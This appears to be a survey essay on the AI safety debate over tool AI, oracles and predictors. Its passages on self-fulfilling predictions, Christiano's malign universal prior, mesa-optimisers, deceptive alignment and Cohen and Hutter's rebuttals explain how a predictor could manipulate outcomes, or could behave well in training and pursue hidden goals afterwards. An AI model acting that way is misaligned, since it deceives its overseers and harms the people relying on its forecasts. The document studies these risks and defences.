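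The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training finds neither. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best possible tool would score 80 and the best possible agent 95. A company with a fixed budget might get its tool to 75, because every training example contains a correct answer, but its agent only to 60, because most of the agent's early actions receive no reward. The company would sell the tool because it scored higher.

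Branwen attached two conditions to the proof. The agent must have enough data to learn when not to act, and it must operate long enough for the benefits of its experiments to outweigh the losses they cause. He also called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". LeCun's table suggests that the conditions are hard to meet, since a system learning from occasional rewards gets very little information from each attempt. Where a single bad experiment could be disastrous, as in running a power grid, exploring may never be worth the risk.

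Branwen also used the word "action" too broadly, counting attention as an action inside the computation. Attention is the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. The Transformer consists largely of attention, and GPT learned to use it through ordinary next-word training, with no rewards. If using attention is agency, GPT had some, but not the kind that made people afraid of agents. Attention makes an image classifier better at classifying, but the classifier still does nothing else. Several of Branwen's examples therefore show how to improve a tool, not that tools must become agents in Karnofsky's sense.

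The economic argument survives these objections better. It assumes only that owners will want to take people out of the process once the machine is good enough, so it doesn't depend on agents learning faster. It also doesn't imply that predictors are safe. Branwen pointed out that a tool could be very unsafe because it becomes stupid outside routine use.

### Christiano's advice to study what exists

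In 2015, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at Berkeley, argued in *Unsupervised learning and AI control* that safety work should concentrate on reinforcement learning. The blog post, which the reference site Arbital republished, is undated, but it quotes something LeCun wrote "last year" in a question session on Reddit. That session took place in May 2014, and FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* and *Reddit AMA with Yann LeCun* (2014) both excerpt it.

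Christiano used "reinforcement learning" very broadly, for any system that optimises an objective defined by external feedback, and he included supervised learning. He also said that efficient prediction and density estimation (learning how probable different data are) fitted the same framework, because for safety purposes they resembled supervised learning. Next-word predictors are therefore among the systems he wanted people to study, though a reader going only by his title could easily conclude the opposite.

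Many researchers expected that an advanced system trained by unsupervised learning would discover the same concepts people use, in a form precise enough for people to give it instructions in those terms. Christiano did not think anyone should count on this. His example was a system that recognises which scenes contain humans. If people train it to reproduce human labels, a more capable version will match the labels more closely, including the wrong ones. Researchers hoped that an unsupervised system would instead learn which scenes "really" contain humans, and so be right where the labellers were wrong. If the concept were "good" instead of "human", a great deal would depend on whether it did.

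His three reasons were that nobody knew what future unsupervised learning would look like, that people's assumptions about it were vague, and that the best available model was existing unsupervised learning, which amounted mostly to good prediction.

He also thought safety researchers should work on existing techniques, because they could understand these better and run experiments on them, and because the results would be especially useful if powerful AI arrived surprisingly soon. He proposed thinking more about unsupervised learning as its methods matured. LeCun's 2014 remarks on Reddit, recorded by FastML, support the view that these methods were still immature. LeCun thought everyone agreed that the future lay in unsupervised learning, but he said few of them believed they had found a good way to do it.

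His remaining reason was that reinforcement learning would probably stay useful even if unsupervised learning came to dominate. Reinforcement learning might help organise a powerful system internally, or engineers might use unsupervised learning to build a system's knowledge and then supervised fine-tuning to get useful behaviour from it, as OpenAI did with GPT three years later.

Christiano's caveats make his position milder than his advice alone suggests. He expected significant advances in unsupervised learning and expected them to matter for safety. He thought future systems would learn a new word quickly, or handle a task without any examples of it. His advice was a claim about research method, not a forecast. He thought better unsupervised learning should make people somewhat more optimistic, but not enough to change what they should work on. He did not recommend it as a project for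 safety researchers because it was already a popular subject.

Christiano complained of neglect too, but his complaint was the reverse of the later one. He wrote that very few people had thought seriously about how to control AI if reinforcement learning remained dominant. The AI researchers he spoke to expected unsupervised learning to remove many of the problems, for instance by letting users give instructions in ordinary language. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, mostly expected that unsupervised learning would not remove them by default. He had the impression that MIRI's researchers thought everyone was probably doomed if people had only the available kind of reinforcement learning, so they worked on problems they thought people would have to solve before an unsupervised system could take its goals from the concepts it had learned.

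Christiano himself did not especially favour agent-centred approaches. In *Research directions in AI control*, another post on Arbital, he called imitating human behaviour "especially promising" as an approach that might still work for more capable systems. Imitation is a form of prediction, since the system learns what a person would do next. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which lists five practical problems concerning accidents in machine learning.

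### Capable systems that are not agents

K. Eric Drexler and Rohin Shah disputed the link between intelligence and agency. Drexler circulated most of *Reframing Superintelligence* as online documents between December 2016 and November 2018. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources and then stops.

Drexler argued that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour. His main example was translation. A perfect translator would need to know a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, which it could learn from enormous quantities of text, but its job would still be to turn one passage into another. Optimising it hard for quality and speed would remove any computation that did not help with the passage, including any scheming about the future. Drexler proposed using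 text in a similar way to predict what people would approve of, and noted that "Predictive models are not themselves rational agents".

Bostrom had argued that a wide range of goals would lead a machine to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help achieve almost any goal. Drexler replied that this holds for goals without limits in scope or time. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and more resources next year would not help with that. Bostrom had also argued that any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so a superintelligent machine could in principle have a goal this limited.

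Drexler argued that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce agents. The training system gives rewards, and the trained network is its product. Researchers had used rewards to design neural networks and to train attention mechanisms, neither of which is an agent. A reward used in training is also not the same as a goal of the trained network. When DeepMind trained one system on many Atari games, it had to adjust the scores to keep them useful for training, because it could not add them up as if they measured a single kind of value.

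This also answers Branwen. Somebody has to choose the data and design the experiments, but the finished product doesn't have to. A developer or a separate AI service can do both and then deliver a translator that only translates.

Drexler still thought reinforcement learning could be dangerous. He imagined a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. He also expected bad actors to use safe services.

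Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler for LessWrong in January 2019, did not find the point about rewards reassuring. People worried about a trained network that goes on learning or planning while it runs, and distinguishing the training system from its product does not rule that out. Wei Dai, a regular LessWrong contributor, asked why someone would not build an agent out of services as soon as they could. Tallinn had made much the same point about his "master" program.

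Shah agreed that services would come first, but he also expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could make one. In deep learning, single systems trained end to end had repeatedly beaten systems that people assembled from parts. This had happened in vision and language, and seemed to be happening in robotics.

Drexler doubted that anyone would gain by training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks. Shah thought they would, but pictured the resulting system as an agent. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, fit neither view well, because it was a single model that attempted many different tasks without being rewarded for the results. But it did those tasks too poorly to refute either view that year. More than four years after Drexler's report, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticised the report for neglecting foundation models,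 which developers train once and adapt to many uses.

Shah's own argument about agency was more abstract. A standard line of reasoning held that a sufficiently intelligent system must have consistent preferences, or others could exploit it, and would therefore act as if it were maximising some utility function. Safety writers often inferred that it would pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, reconstructs his objection as the argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. So we learn nothing about whether a system has goals from knowing that it maximises a utility function.

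For a language model, we can define a function that equals 1 when the model outputs exactly the probabilities it does output, and 0 otherwise. The model maximises this function perfectly, but a rock also maximises a function defined in the same way. The reply accepted that the argument was sound but objected that it missed a connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021) also defended such a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. If she is right, there is real pressure towards goals, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent system must have them.

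In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) thought advanced AI would probably pursue goals anyway, for economic reasons, a view close to Branwen's, but that people could look for alternatives. His suggestions included Drexler's services and a system that follows spoken instructions with common sense, but not a next-word predictor. In the comments, Steven Byrnes proposed adding an oracle that does not consider the effects of its own answers, and a model of the world that people could browse.

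Shah put systems that imitate people in an uncertain middle category, because their behaviour follows a goal but the goal is someone else's. Language models trained on human writing are hard to classify for the same reason. A network may have to reproduce some of a purposeful person's planning to predict what that person will write in an unfamiliar situation.

Wei Dai was about equally pessimistic about systems with goals and systems without them. Even so, one advantage he saw in studying goal-directed agents was that theory about them already existed, whereas work on the alternatives would have to start from scratch.

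Shah's post also recalls that when he entered the field, nearly everything he read took for granted that a superintelligent machine would maximise some utility function over the long term. Few people stated this as an assumption, which made it hard to question, and he had trouble imagining any other way to think about the problem. He guessed that others were in the same position, which fits Drexler's complaint about the field.

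### After GPT and BERT

Christiano advised working on existing techniques, but he also proposed returning to unsupervised learning as it matured. By the end of 2018 it had produced GPT and BERT, so a researcher who followed the 2015 post closely would have begun experimenting with them around then. Learning from feedback would still have been worth studying, but increasingly as something to add to a predictor.

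Branwen's prediction that agents would outcompete tools did not become outdated in the same way. GPT-2 deserved attention even if it was a passing stage, because Branwen expected agents to come from people giving tools more freedom. LeCun's proposed agent had a predictor at its centre, so a better predictor would have made it more capable.

Only a belief that prediction was safe could have justified ignoring language models indefinitely. None of these writers gave that belief as a reason for working on reinforcement learning. Drexler came closest to holding it, at least about the dangers people associated with agents, but he wanted safety researchers to spend less time on reward-seeking agents.

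## Formal models of how a predictor could go wrong

Drexler had argued that predictive models are not agents, but a system can do harm without being one. Between 2016 and 2019, several safety writers worked out in detail how a system built only to predict might go wrong. Some studied predictions that change the events they describe, and others asked whether a good enough predictor would contain something with goals of its own.

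### When a prediction changes the outcome

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true partly because somebody announced it. The patient who kills himself after a machine tells him he is doomed is one example. In the classic example, which the Wikipedia article *Self-fulfilling prophecy* attributes to Merton, people's belief that a bank is insolvent may help to make it insolvent.

A bank also keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator publishes a computer's estimate of the chance that a certain bank will fail this year. If the published risk is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.2. If it is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. Write p for the announced risk and f(p) for the actual risk once people have heard it:

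f(p) = 0.2 if p < 0.5, and 0.95 if p ≥ 0.5

Two announcements are self-consistent, meaning that they are still accurate after people react to them. They are 0.2 and 0.95.

Now score the computer by squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The expected error is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term is the penalty for announcing the wrong risk. The second remains even when the announced risk is correct, because the outcome for a bank with a risk of 0.2 is still uncertain.

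| Announced risk | Actual risk | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.1700 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1600 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.2000 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.1700 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.0700 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

A system that chooses announcements by their expected score will announce a 0.95 probability of failure and cause a run on a bank that would probably have survived. The forecast is accurate, and the system has no goal concerning the bank itself. It chooses 0.95 because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict, which gives the system a better score.

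Changing the scoring formula does not help. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only an honest report gets the best expected score if the report does not affect the outcome. Hudson (2025) pointed out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all such rules also give better expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain.

Ordinary gradient training doesn't choose announcements in this way. It waits for the outcome, treats it as a fixed fact and moves p to reduce the error. With y held constant, the derivative of (p − y)² is 2(p − y), so a learning rate of η gives, on average,

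new p = p + 2η(f(p) − p)

The announcement moves towards f(p). If 2η is 0.1 and the regulator repeats the exercise every year with a similar bank, an announcement that starts at 0.40 goes to 0.38, then 0.362, and so on towards 0.2. One that starts at 0.60 goes to 0.635, then about 0.667, and so on towards 0.95. Each settles at the self-consistent answer on its side of the line. The update never compares the error of 0.16 at 0.2 with the error of 0.0475 at 0.95, so it does not favour the answer with the lower error. Byrnes relied on the same property in August 2019 when he argued that gradient descent only looks backwards.

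These are averages, and chance can still move an announcement across 0.5. At this learning rate, five failures in a row would raise it from 0.2 to above 0.5, and the probability of that is about 1 in 3,000. Crossing back from 0.95 would take seven survivals in a row, and the probability of that is about one in a billion. Over a very long period the system would therefore spend most of its time at 0.95, even though nothing in its training favours that answer. A lower learning rate makes both crossings much rarer.

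### Armstrong's oracles

Stuart Armstrong, who had criticised tool AI in 2012, wrote several posts on self-fulfilling predictions in 2019. In one, he simulated an oracle that had to predict a number between −5 and 5, where the number depended on the prediction.

One version ignored its own influence and announced the average of all the outcomes it had seen. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times, for 10,000 rounds each. In 69.3% of the runs it settled at 4, which was self-consistent but had an average squared error of 16. Another self-consistent answer, −2, had an error of 1. In the remaining runs it got stuck at −5, the lowest number allowed. Its errors were smaller while it was still learning than after it had settled.

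Another version tried 101 predictions and kept the one with the smallest error. It found 2.5, an answer Armstrong had planted to represent tricking the users or hacking the experiment, and gave that answer every time from then on. So a predictor that ignores its own influence can still produce a bad outcome, but it does not search for answers like 2.5. When Armstrong allowed the searching version only 11 possible answers, none of which was 2.5, it chose −2 or −3 instead.

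Armstrong preferred a design called the counterfactual oracle, which gets a score only when nobody reads its answer. The oracle makes a prediction, and a random process sometimes erases it before anyone sees it. When the prediction is erased, the system compares it with what happened and learns from the difference. Otherwise, people read the prediction, but it does not count towards the score. The oracle therefore cannot improve its score by influencing its readers.

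If the bank's risk is 0.2 when nobody reads the forecast, a forecast of p has an expected error of (p − 0.2)² + 0.16 on the scored occasions. The best answer is 0.2, and a forecast of 0.95 would give an error of about 0.72. When the regulator publishes the 0.2, depositors stay calm and the forecast is still accurate.

Paul Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward. Armstrong (2019) answered in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it did not. An ordinary sequence predictor would be enough if its record of past observations included a special message whenever an erasure occurred. Users could then get its forecast of the next observation given that message. They could also compare this with its forecast without the message. A large difference would suggest that publication could change the outcome.

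The design removes the incentive to manipulate people, but its answers can still do harm. Suppose the risk would be 0.7 if nobody read the forecast. The oracle would report 0.7, the regulator would publish it, and depositors would panic and raise the risk to 0.95. The forecast would be damaging, and it would also be wrong, because it assumed that nobody would read it. The design also no longer guarantees that the incentive is gone if other oracles are publishing similar forecasts, since erasing one oracle's answer does not erase theirs.

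### Scoring predictors against each other

Some predictions make themselves false. In one of Hudson's examples, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A prediction of 90% brings the risk down to 20%, and a prediction of 20% leaves it at 90%. Gradient training would push the prediction back and forth across 70%. A system that chose the best-scoring prediction would output exactly 70%, which is just low enough that these patients wouldn't get the extra care, and more of them would die.

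The hospital could instead ask what would happen with and without the extra care. These conditional predictions do not depend on how people respond to them. But they give the predictor a new way to influence events, because it can steer people towards one option by giving a false prediction about another.

Hudson takes an example from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent a predictor from gaining by lying when there is only one predictor and people simply take the option that looks best. To apply their numbers to a bank, suppose a regulator must choose between rescue plan A, which would save the bank with probability 0.5, and plan B, which would save it with probability 0.25. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it is honest, the regulator picks A, and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims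 that A would work only 20% of the time, the regulator picks B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If only one of two predictors gives a deliberately false forecast for plan A, and the regulator believes the more favourable forecast for each plan, the regulator still picks A. The predictor that gave the false forecast scores −0.92 and the other scores −0.69, so the first has a net score of about −0.22. Even if a false forecast did change the plan, the outcome would be easier for both predictors to forecast, so neither would gain on the other.

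Hudson also trained models in a toy environment. Those trained on the zero-sum objective did not learn to manipulate, even where manipulation would have been rewarded under ordinary scoring. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and it worked faster and more thoroughly than only removing the incentive. These results are encouraging, but the main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and a toy environment can't show how well the method would work on a large language model.

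### Predict-O-Matic

On 15 October 2019 Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story about a machine that predicts whatever people ask it to. It was much more popular than most forum posts on prediction. LessWrong's index page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, last edited in February 2025, lists the story with 354 points and Byrnes's post on self-supervised learning, published two months earlier, with 29. Readers can vote years later, so these scores don't reflect interest in 2019 alone.

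An engineer in the story argues that a prediction is not really separate from the event it predicts. If the machine calculates the probability of an event given that it will predict that event, the answer has to be 1. On this reasoning, the machine could treat any prediction as self-confirming.

Two days later, Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a predictor would not behave like this by default, and offered $100 to anyone who could clearly explain what might go wrong. He argued that a learning program handles data about itself like any other data, and that it cannot use its answer as an input while still working it out.

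Maxwell compared this with a stock analyst who thinks that a company's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing a column that says so, the analyst realises that it will make investors sell, which would prove the prediction wrong. So the analyst looks for a prediction that will stay true after people have read it. Maxwell argued that this search is an extra step that a plain predictor doesn't need.

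In the comments, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the argument depends on how the machine is trained. He agreed with Maxwell about training on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, where no prediction can affect its own score. But if the machine makes predictions about the real world, people react, and the score depends on what happens next, then training that tries random changes and keeps whatever works would favour self-fulfilling predictions. Maxwell said that this sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden answered that a company might think it was training an ordinary predictor when it was doing something closer to that.

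His case was weaker for gradient descent, as he recognised, because each update treats the data as unaffected by the machine's predictions. Hudson's paper lists other ways this protection could fail. A trained network might itself search for high-scoring predictions, or developers might train many models and keep the most accurate. A model might also learn from historical data alone and then behave differently once its answers could influence events. Predicting the next word in a fixed dataset, as GPT-2 did, meets Maxwell's condition during training but doesn't rule out any of these failures.

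Demski added that self-fulfilling predictions can develop through repeated interaction between a person and the machine, even if the learning program does not search for them. Suppose someone keeps asking the machine what they are going to do, and often does what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next predictions become even better suggestions.

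Vanessa Kosoy, another safety researcher, gave a small model of this. Whenever the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise. Whenever it predicts B, B always happens. The machine ignores its own influence, estimates how often each outcome occurs, and predicts each one at that rate. If it predicts B with frequency f, then B happens with frequency

f + 0.01(1 − f)

which is slightly more than f. So the estimate rises, the machine predicts B more often, and in the limit it predicts nothing else.

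The limit may not matter in practice, because a machine that gives equal weight to every past round changes its predictions more and more slowly. On average, it would need about 10³⁰ times as many rounds as it had already seen to halve how often A occurred.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at MIRI, disputed Maxwell's claim that a predictor would treat itself as just another object. He argued that if the data contained enough information about the predictor, the trained network would need a model of itself, which would duplicate its machinery for making predictions. Since training favours simple networks, he expected the network to use the same parts for predicting and for modelling itself. Maxwell replied that a network doesn't automatically know how it works, just as people are not born knowing neuroscience.

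Hubinger supported his side of the argument about a hypothetical system with the example of GPT-2, in which training produces all the prediction machinery, with no separately written code for it. GPT-2 came up only to illustrate a point about how networks store information, and nobody in the exchange proposed testing it.

### The universal prior argument

Kosoy also warned that some of a predictor's hypotheses might be intelligent agents. Christiano had made a similar argument in 2016 about an ideal predictor that no one could build.

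Solomonoff induction treats every possible computer program as a potential explanation of the data. A program L bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor discards programs whose output does not match the observations so far, and combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. The starting weights, called the universal prior, take no account of how long a program needs to run.

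Christiano imagined somebody using this method to predict data from a camera and basing important decisions on the results. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve and spread through it.
2. The beings work out the laws of their universe and realise that it may be one of the programs that some predictor is considering. By controlling the program's output, they could influence the predictor's users.
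3. They identify the simplest ways in which someone might read data out of their universe, and take control of those places. This costs them little.
4. They look for worlds where people use the universal prior to make important decisions, pick one at random, and output the data that people there would observe.
5. If they happen to pick the world with the camera, their program matches the data and keeps its weight while the predictor discards others.
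6. At a critical moment they output a false prediction that serves their own interests.

Honest programs would match the camera too, so the beings gain influence only if their program is comparatively short. Christiano thought it might be, because an honest program has to specify both the laws of physics and the camera's exact location in the universe. He expected the beings' initial share of the prior to be perhaps more than one part in a million or a billion, which is very large for one kind of explanation among all possible programs. He thought their share would probably become the largest part of the prior wherever people used the prior for important decisions.

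Michael Cohen of Berkeley and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind reject this step. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, compare the beings' program with one that leaves out the beings and samples directly from important worlds. The comparison is easier to see with invented lengths:

| Program | What it specifies | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain physics | Laws of nature (200 bits), the camera's location (300 bits) | 500 bits |
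| Simulated beings | A universe whose beings behave as described (100 bits), which important place they picked (250 bits) | 350 bits |
| Important worlds, no beings | What makes a place important (D bits), which one it is (250 bits) | 250 + D bits |

The beings outweigh plain physics by a factor of 2¹⁵⁰ because they choose only among important places, while the plain program has to specify one place out of all of them. But the program in the last row has the same advantage. If D is below 100, it outweighs the beings, and it never makes a treacherous prediction. So the disagreement is about whether it takes fewer bits to define importance directly or to simulate a universe whose inhabitants would work it out. Cohen and Hutter think the direct definition is much simpler, but nobody has measured either length.

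Cohen had made a different objection in 2021. He described each program as a machine that calculates on a work tape and writes its results on a separate output tape. The beings live on the work tape, and nothing that happens on the output tape can affect them. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally simple one that writes a 0. So the beings can't tell what output their actions would produce, and they can't reliably send a false prediction at a chosen moment. They can infer only that their world's output has matched somebody's data so far, since otherwise nobody would still be running it. Any change might end the simulation, so Cohen expected most of them to prefer not to change anything.

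The LessWrong post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the beings could not do the necessary research either. No computer program can calculate the universal prior exactly, so the beings can study only worlds that use some approximation. A useful approximation would favour fast programs, because its users have to wait for the answers. The beings' program has to simulate a universe before it outputs anything, which makes it extremely slow, so a practical predictor would give it little weight.

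A commenter replied that the beings would not need to reproduce the whole predictor, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without copying the government. The commenter added that theorists often start with an idealised case and adjust it to fit reality later.

The post's answer was that some idealisations leave out what determines the result. For example, when air flows past a wing, a thin layer next to the surface behaves differently from the rest. A model that ignores this layer because it is thin will be badly wrong about the forces on the wing. Limits on computing power might be just as important for predictors.

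People still disagree about the malign prior argument. In an April 2025 post, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth found the argument more credible than before but kept many reservations. Christiano claimed only that it might apply to the advanced systems people eventually build.

Cohen thinks idealised models can be useful. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a 2024 paper he co-wrote, uses Solomonoff induction to argue that a reward-seeking system can behave badly even when its training penalises it for departing from what a model imitating people would do. The paper describes the algorithm as unrealistic but treats it as a formal version of extremely careful reasoning, so a failure there is a reason to worry about real systems as they become more careful reasoners.

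A formal model of a failure is a good reason to look for the same failure in real systems, but it doesn't show how often they will have it. Christiano's argument, if every step is correct, shows that a predictor could give weight to a hostile hypothesis when it considers all programs and ignores their running time. GPT-2 did a fixed amount of computation for each token, too little to simulate a universe. Whether a trained network contains something hostile and much smaller depends on what gradient descent finds, which the universal prior does not describe.

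### Inner optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) used the term "mesa-optimizer" for an inner optimiser, a goal-directed process that arises inside a trained network without anyone designing it in.

The most worrying case in "Risks from Learned Optimization" was deceptive alignment, in which training happens to produce an inner optimiser whose goal differs from the one its developers intended. The optimiser also represents the fact that bad results in training will lead to changes in its parameters, and perhaps its goal. It therefore performs well until training is over, and then pursues its own goal. From its performance in training alone, people could not distinguish it from a model that had learned the intended goal.

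In a language model, the inner optimiser would output good next-word predictions throughout training. The loss would fall normally, because it measures only the predictions, not the reason for them.

The paper argued that this could happen but did not claim it was likely. Cohen and Hutter say its examples also concerned systems trained by reinforcement learning, though Hubinger has said the conclusions apply to any kind of machine learning. Extending those conclusions to next-word prediction requires a further argument, because a pure predictor gets no reward for influencing the world.

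David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* came closer to making that argument. He argued that because people plan, a flexible system trained to imitate their decisions should learn something like their planning process, which is itself a form of optimisation. Krueger called this one of the more troubling unsolved problems for several AI safety proposals, and it also arises for language models.

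### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter's paper in *AI Magazine* is the most detailed reply to these arguments. It is about imitation learners, which predict what a person would do in a given situation and then do it. A language model that continues human writing is one example. They begin by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. So a system that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes it towards imitating people well.

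The observation is strongest for situations that resemble the training data. No person has ever had the chance to take over the world, so the data contain no examples of what people do with that chance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also disputes that imitation would keep a system at human level. Developers train such systems on the writing of almost everyone, and the result could have more knowledge than any person, along with fast search and software tools.

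Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for danger separately. The oldest is Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a predictor needs goals to direct its own thinking. They accept for the sake of argument that a predictor might contain a process that decides what to compute next, with the goal of predicting accurately. That process would need a model of what its choices do. The simplest model covers only the calculation, which ends when the prediction is made. A model that included seizing computers would also need a rule for how the process's choices affect the physical world, and the process has never observed any such effect. They conclude that it would not model the world as something it could act on.

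This also bears on deceptive alignment, which requires an optimiser to believe that it is running on a machine on Earth, that training can change it, and that it will be able to act later. Cohen and Hutter argue that nothing in the training of an imitator makes these beliefs useful. The optimiser exists only because it helps with the current prediction, and it could help equally well if it assumed that the world would end after each one.

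That reply is less convincing for a model that learns from the internet, which contains many descriptions of how people train and use language models. The model may need that knowledge to predict text about AI. But Cohen and Hutter are right that this knowledge alone doesn't explain why the model would apply it to itself and care about what happens after training.

Their other objection to deceptive alignment concerns the parameters. A deceptive network still has to predict human behaviour accurately while it is hiding, so some part of it must do the imitation. The only useful job left for the deceptive part is to approve the result every time, and "a rock could do that," they write. Training should therefore replace the deceptive part with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. The deceptive part cannot prevent this, because any output other than approval would make the predictions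 worse.

It is uncertain how quickly that would happen. If the deceptive part never changes an output during training, it does not raise the loss directly, so gradient descent puts little pressure on the network to lose it unless capacity is limited or the training favours simpler networks. The objection is also strongest when imitation and deception use separate parts of the network. If predicting a planner requires planning, as Krueger suggested, the same parts could be useful for both. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument is not conclusive.

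Critics think Krueger confused human competence at planning with perfect planning. People plan fairly well but a little lazily, and no one has ever taken over the world just to make sure a plan succeeds. A predictor that switched to perfect planning would therefore fit the data badly. It would also be oddly complicated, because it would have to imitate people in most situations and plan perfectly in a few.

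They make a similar point about Yudkowsky's 2023 argument that any system able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends will use that ability for itself. A system can calculate which emails would get a factory built without sending them. Another part of the system would have to carry out the plan, and the need to imitate people gives no reason for that part to exist. However, a user could supply it, as the "master" program in Tallinn's 2011 scenario would have done.

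The remaining argument, made by Gwern Branwen in 2022, is that a text predictor might infer that it is in a story about a superintelligent AI and continue the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imagined author is human and does not know how to take over the world, so the continuation would contain a fictional plan rather than a working one.

Cohen also helped design an imitator that would be safer if some of its hypotheses were hostile, described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. With the remaining probability, it asks a human demonstrator what to do. Suppose two explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour are still plausible. One gives action A a probability of 0.7 and action B 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator takes the lower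 figure for each action, so it does A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time.

A hostile explanation alone can't make such a learner do something dangerous. If the hostile explanation gives a harmful action a probability of 0.9 and an accurate one gives it 0.001, the learner uses 0.001. Cohen and colleagues proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability is limited with the imitator in charge, and that requests for help soon become rare. The proof depends on comparing many explanations of the same behaviour, whereas ordinary next-word training produces a single network. In 2024, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* still described a practical version as an open problem and noted that no leading language model used anything like it.

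## The 2019 forum posts on self-supervised learning

While Armstrong and Demski were writing about hypothetical predictors, Steven Byrnes was trying to design a safe general AI that would learn the way GPT-2 did. He had a full-time job and had never published an original idea about AI safety before. He wrote four LessWrong posts on the subject between 22 July and 20 August 2019. In the last one, he found a problem with his main argument.

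### A machine with no concept of itself

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes (2019) imagined a system that takes in all the data on the internet and learns to predict hidden pieces of it. The system might be a distant descendant of GPT-2, a program loosely modelled on the human brain, or Solomonoff induction running on an impossibly powerful computer.

People would use the system by asking it for a forecast. To cure cancer, they would have it search its model of the world for the least improbable scenario in which somebody finds a cure within ten years. If the answer was that a university scientist combines two particular therapies, people would try that combination themselves. A commenter thought this sounded like Karnofsky's tool AI, and Byrnes agreed that it was the same kind of idea.

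Byrnes thought that a self-supervised system with no knowledge of itself could not set out to deceive people or protect itself, because it would not know that it could affect anything. If the system ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that the supercomputer hosted an AI project, but it would have no way to conclude that the project was "me". He hoped programmers could keep the system's knowledge of the world separate from any information about its own processing, and perhaps even prove that the two never mixed.

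One commenter replied that knowing you are part of the world often helps you predict it. The commenter argued that a descendant of GPT-2 could therefore learn this, and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Byrnes conceded that his definitions needed work and withdrew his claim that Solomonoff induction was a clear example.

Another commenter thought the danger came from how a system chooses its text, not from self-awareness. The commenter argued that a system that chooses text for its predicted consequences is an agent whether or not it knows which computer it runs on, and that adding a sentence about that computer to a plain predictor's memory would not make it an agent. This is a better account of the danger, and Byrnes's next design relied much less on the system's ignorance of itself.

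A third commenter described a program whose only goal is to fill its memory with zeros. It happens to find a security flaw, then the network, and eventually kills everyone with radiation, though it has no concept of an outside world. Byrnes distinguished between repeating an action that happened to work, as evolving bacteria do, and choosing an action through foresight. He thought the disasters people feared would almost never happen without foresight. The commenter admitted that the story needed a lot of luck.

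### The case for stopping at oracles

On 7 August Byrnes published two posts. One of them, *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, answered Gwern Branwen's argument that agents would outcompete tools. Byrnes accepted that people would always be tempted to build something more powerful than a safe oracle. But he thought the same was true of any safe design, including a safe agent. People would have to agree to stop somewhere, and he gave reasons for stopping at oracles:

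- An oracle could advise people on how to build a better oracle, or a safe agent, so its limits need not be permanent.
- A rogue employee could turn a restrained agent into an unrestrained one by deleting the restraints. Turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work.
- Inspectors could at least try to enforce a rule that general AI may only put pixels on a screen. They would have much more trouble deciding whether an agent's effects on the world were small enough.

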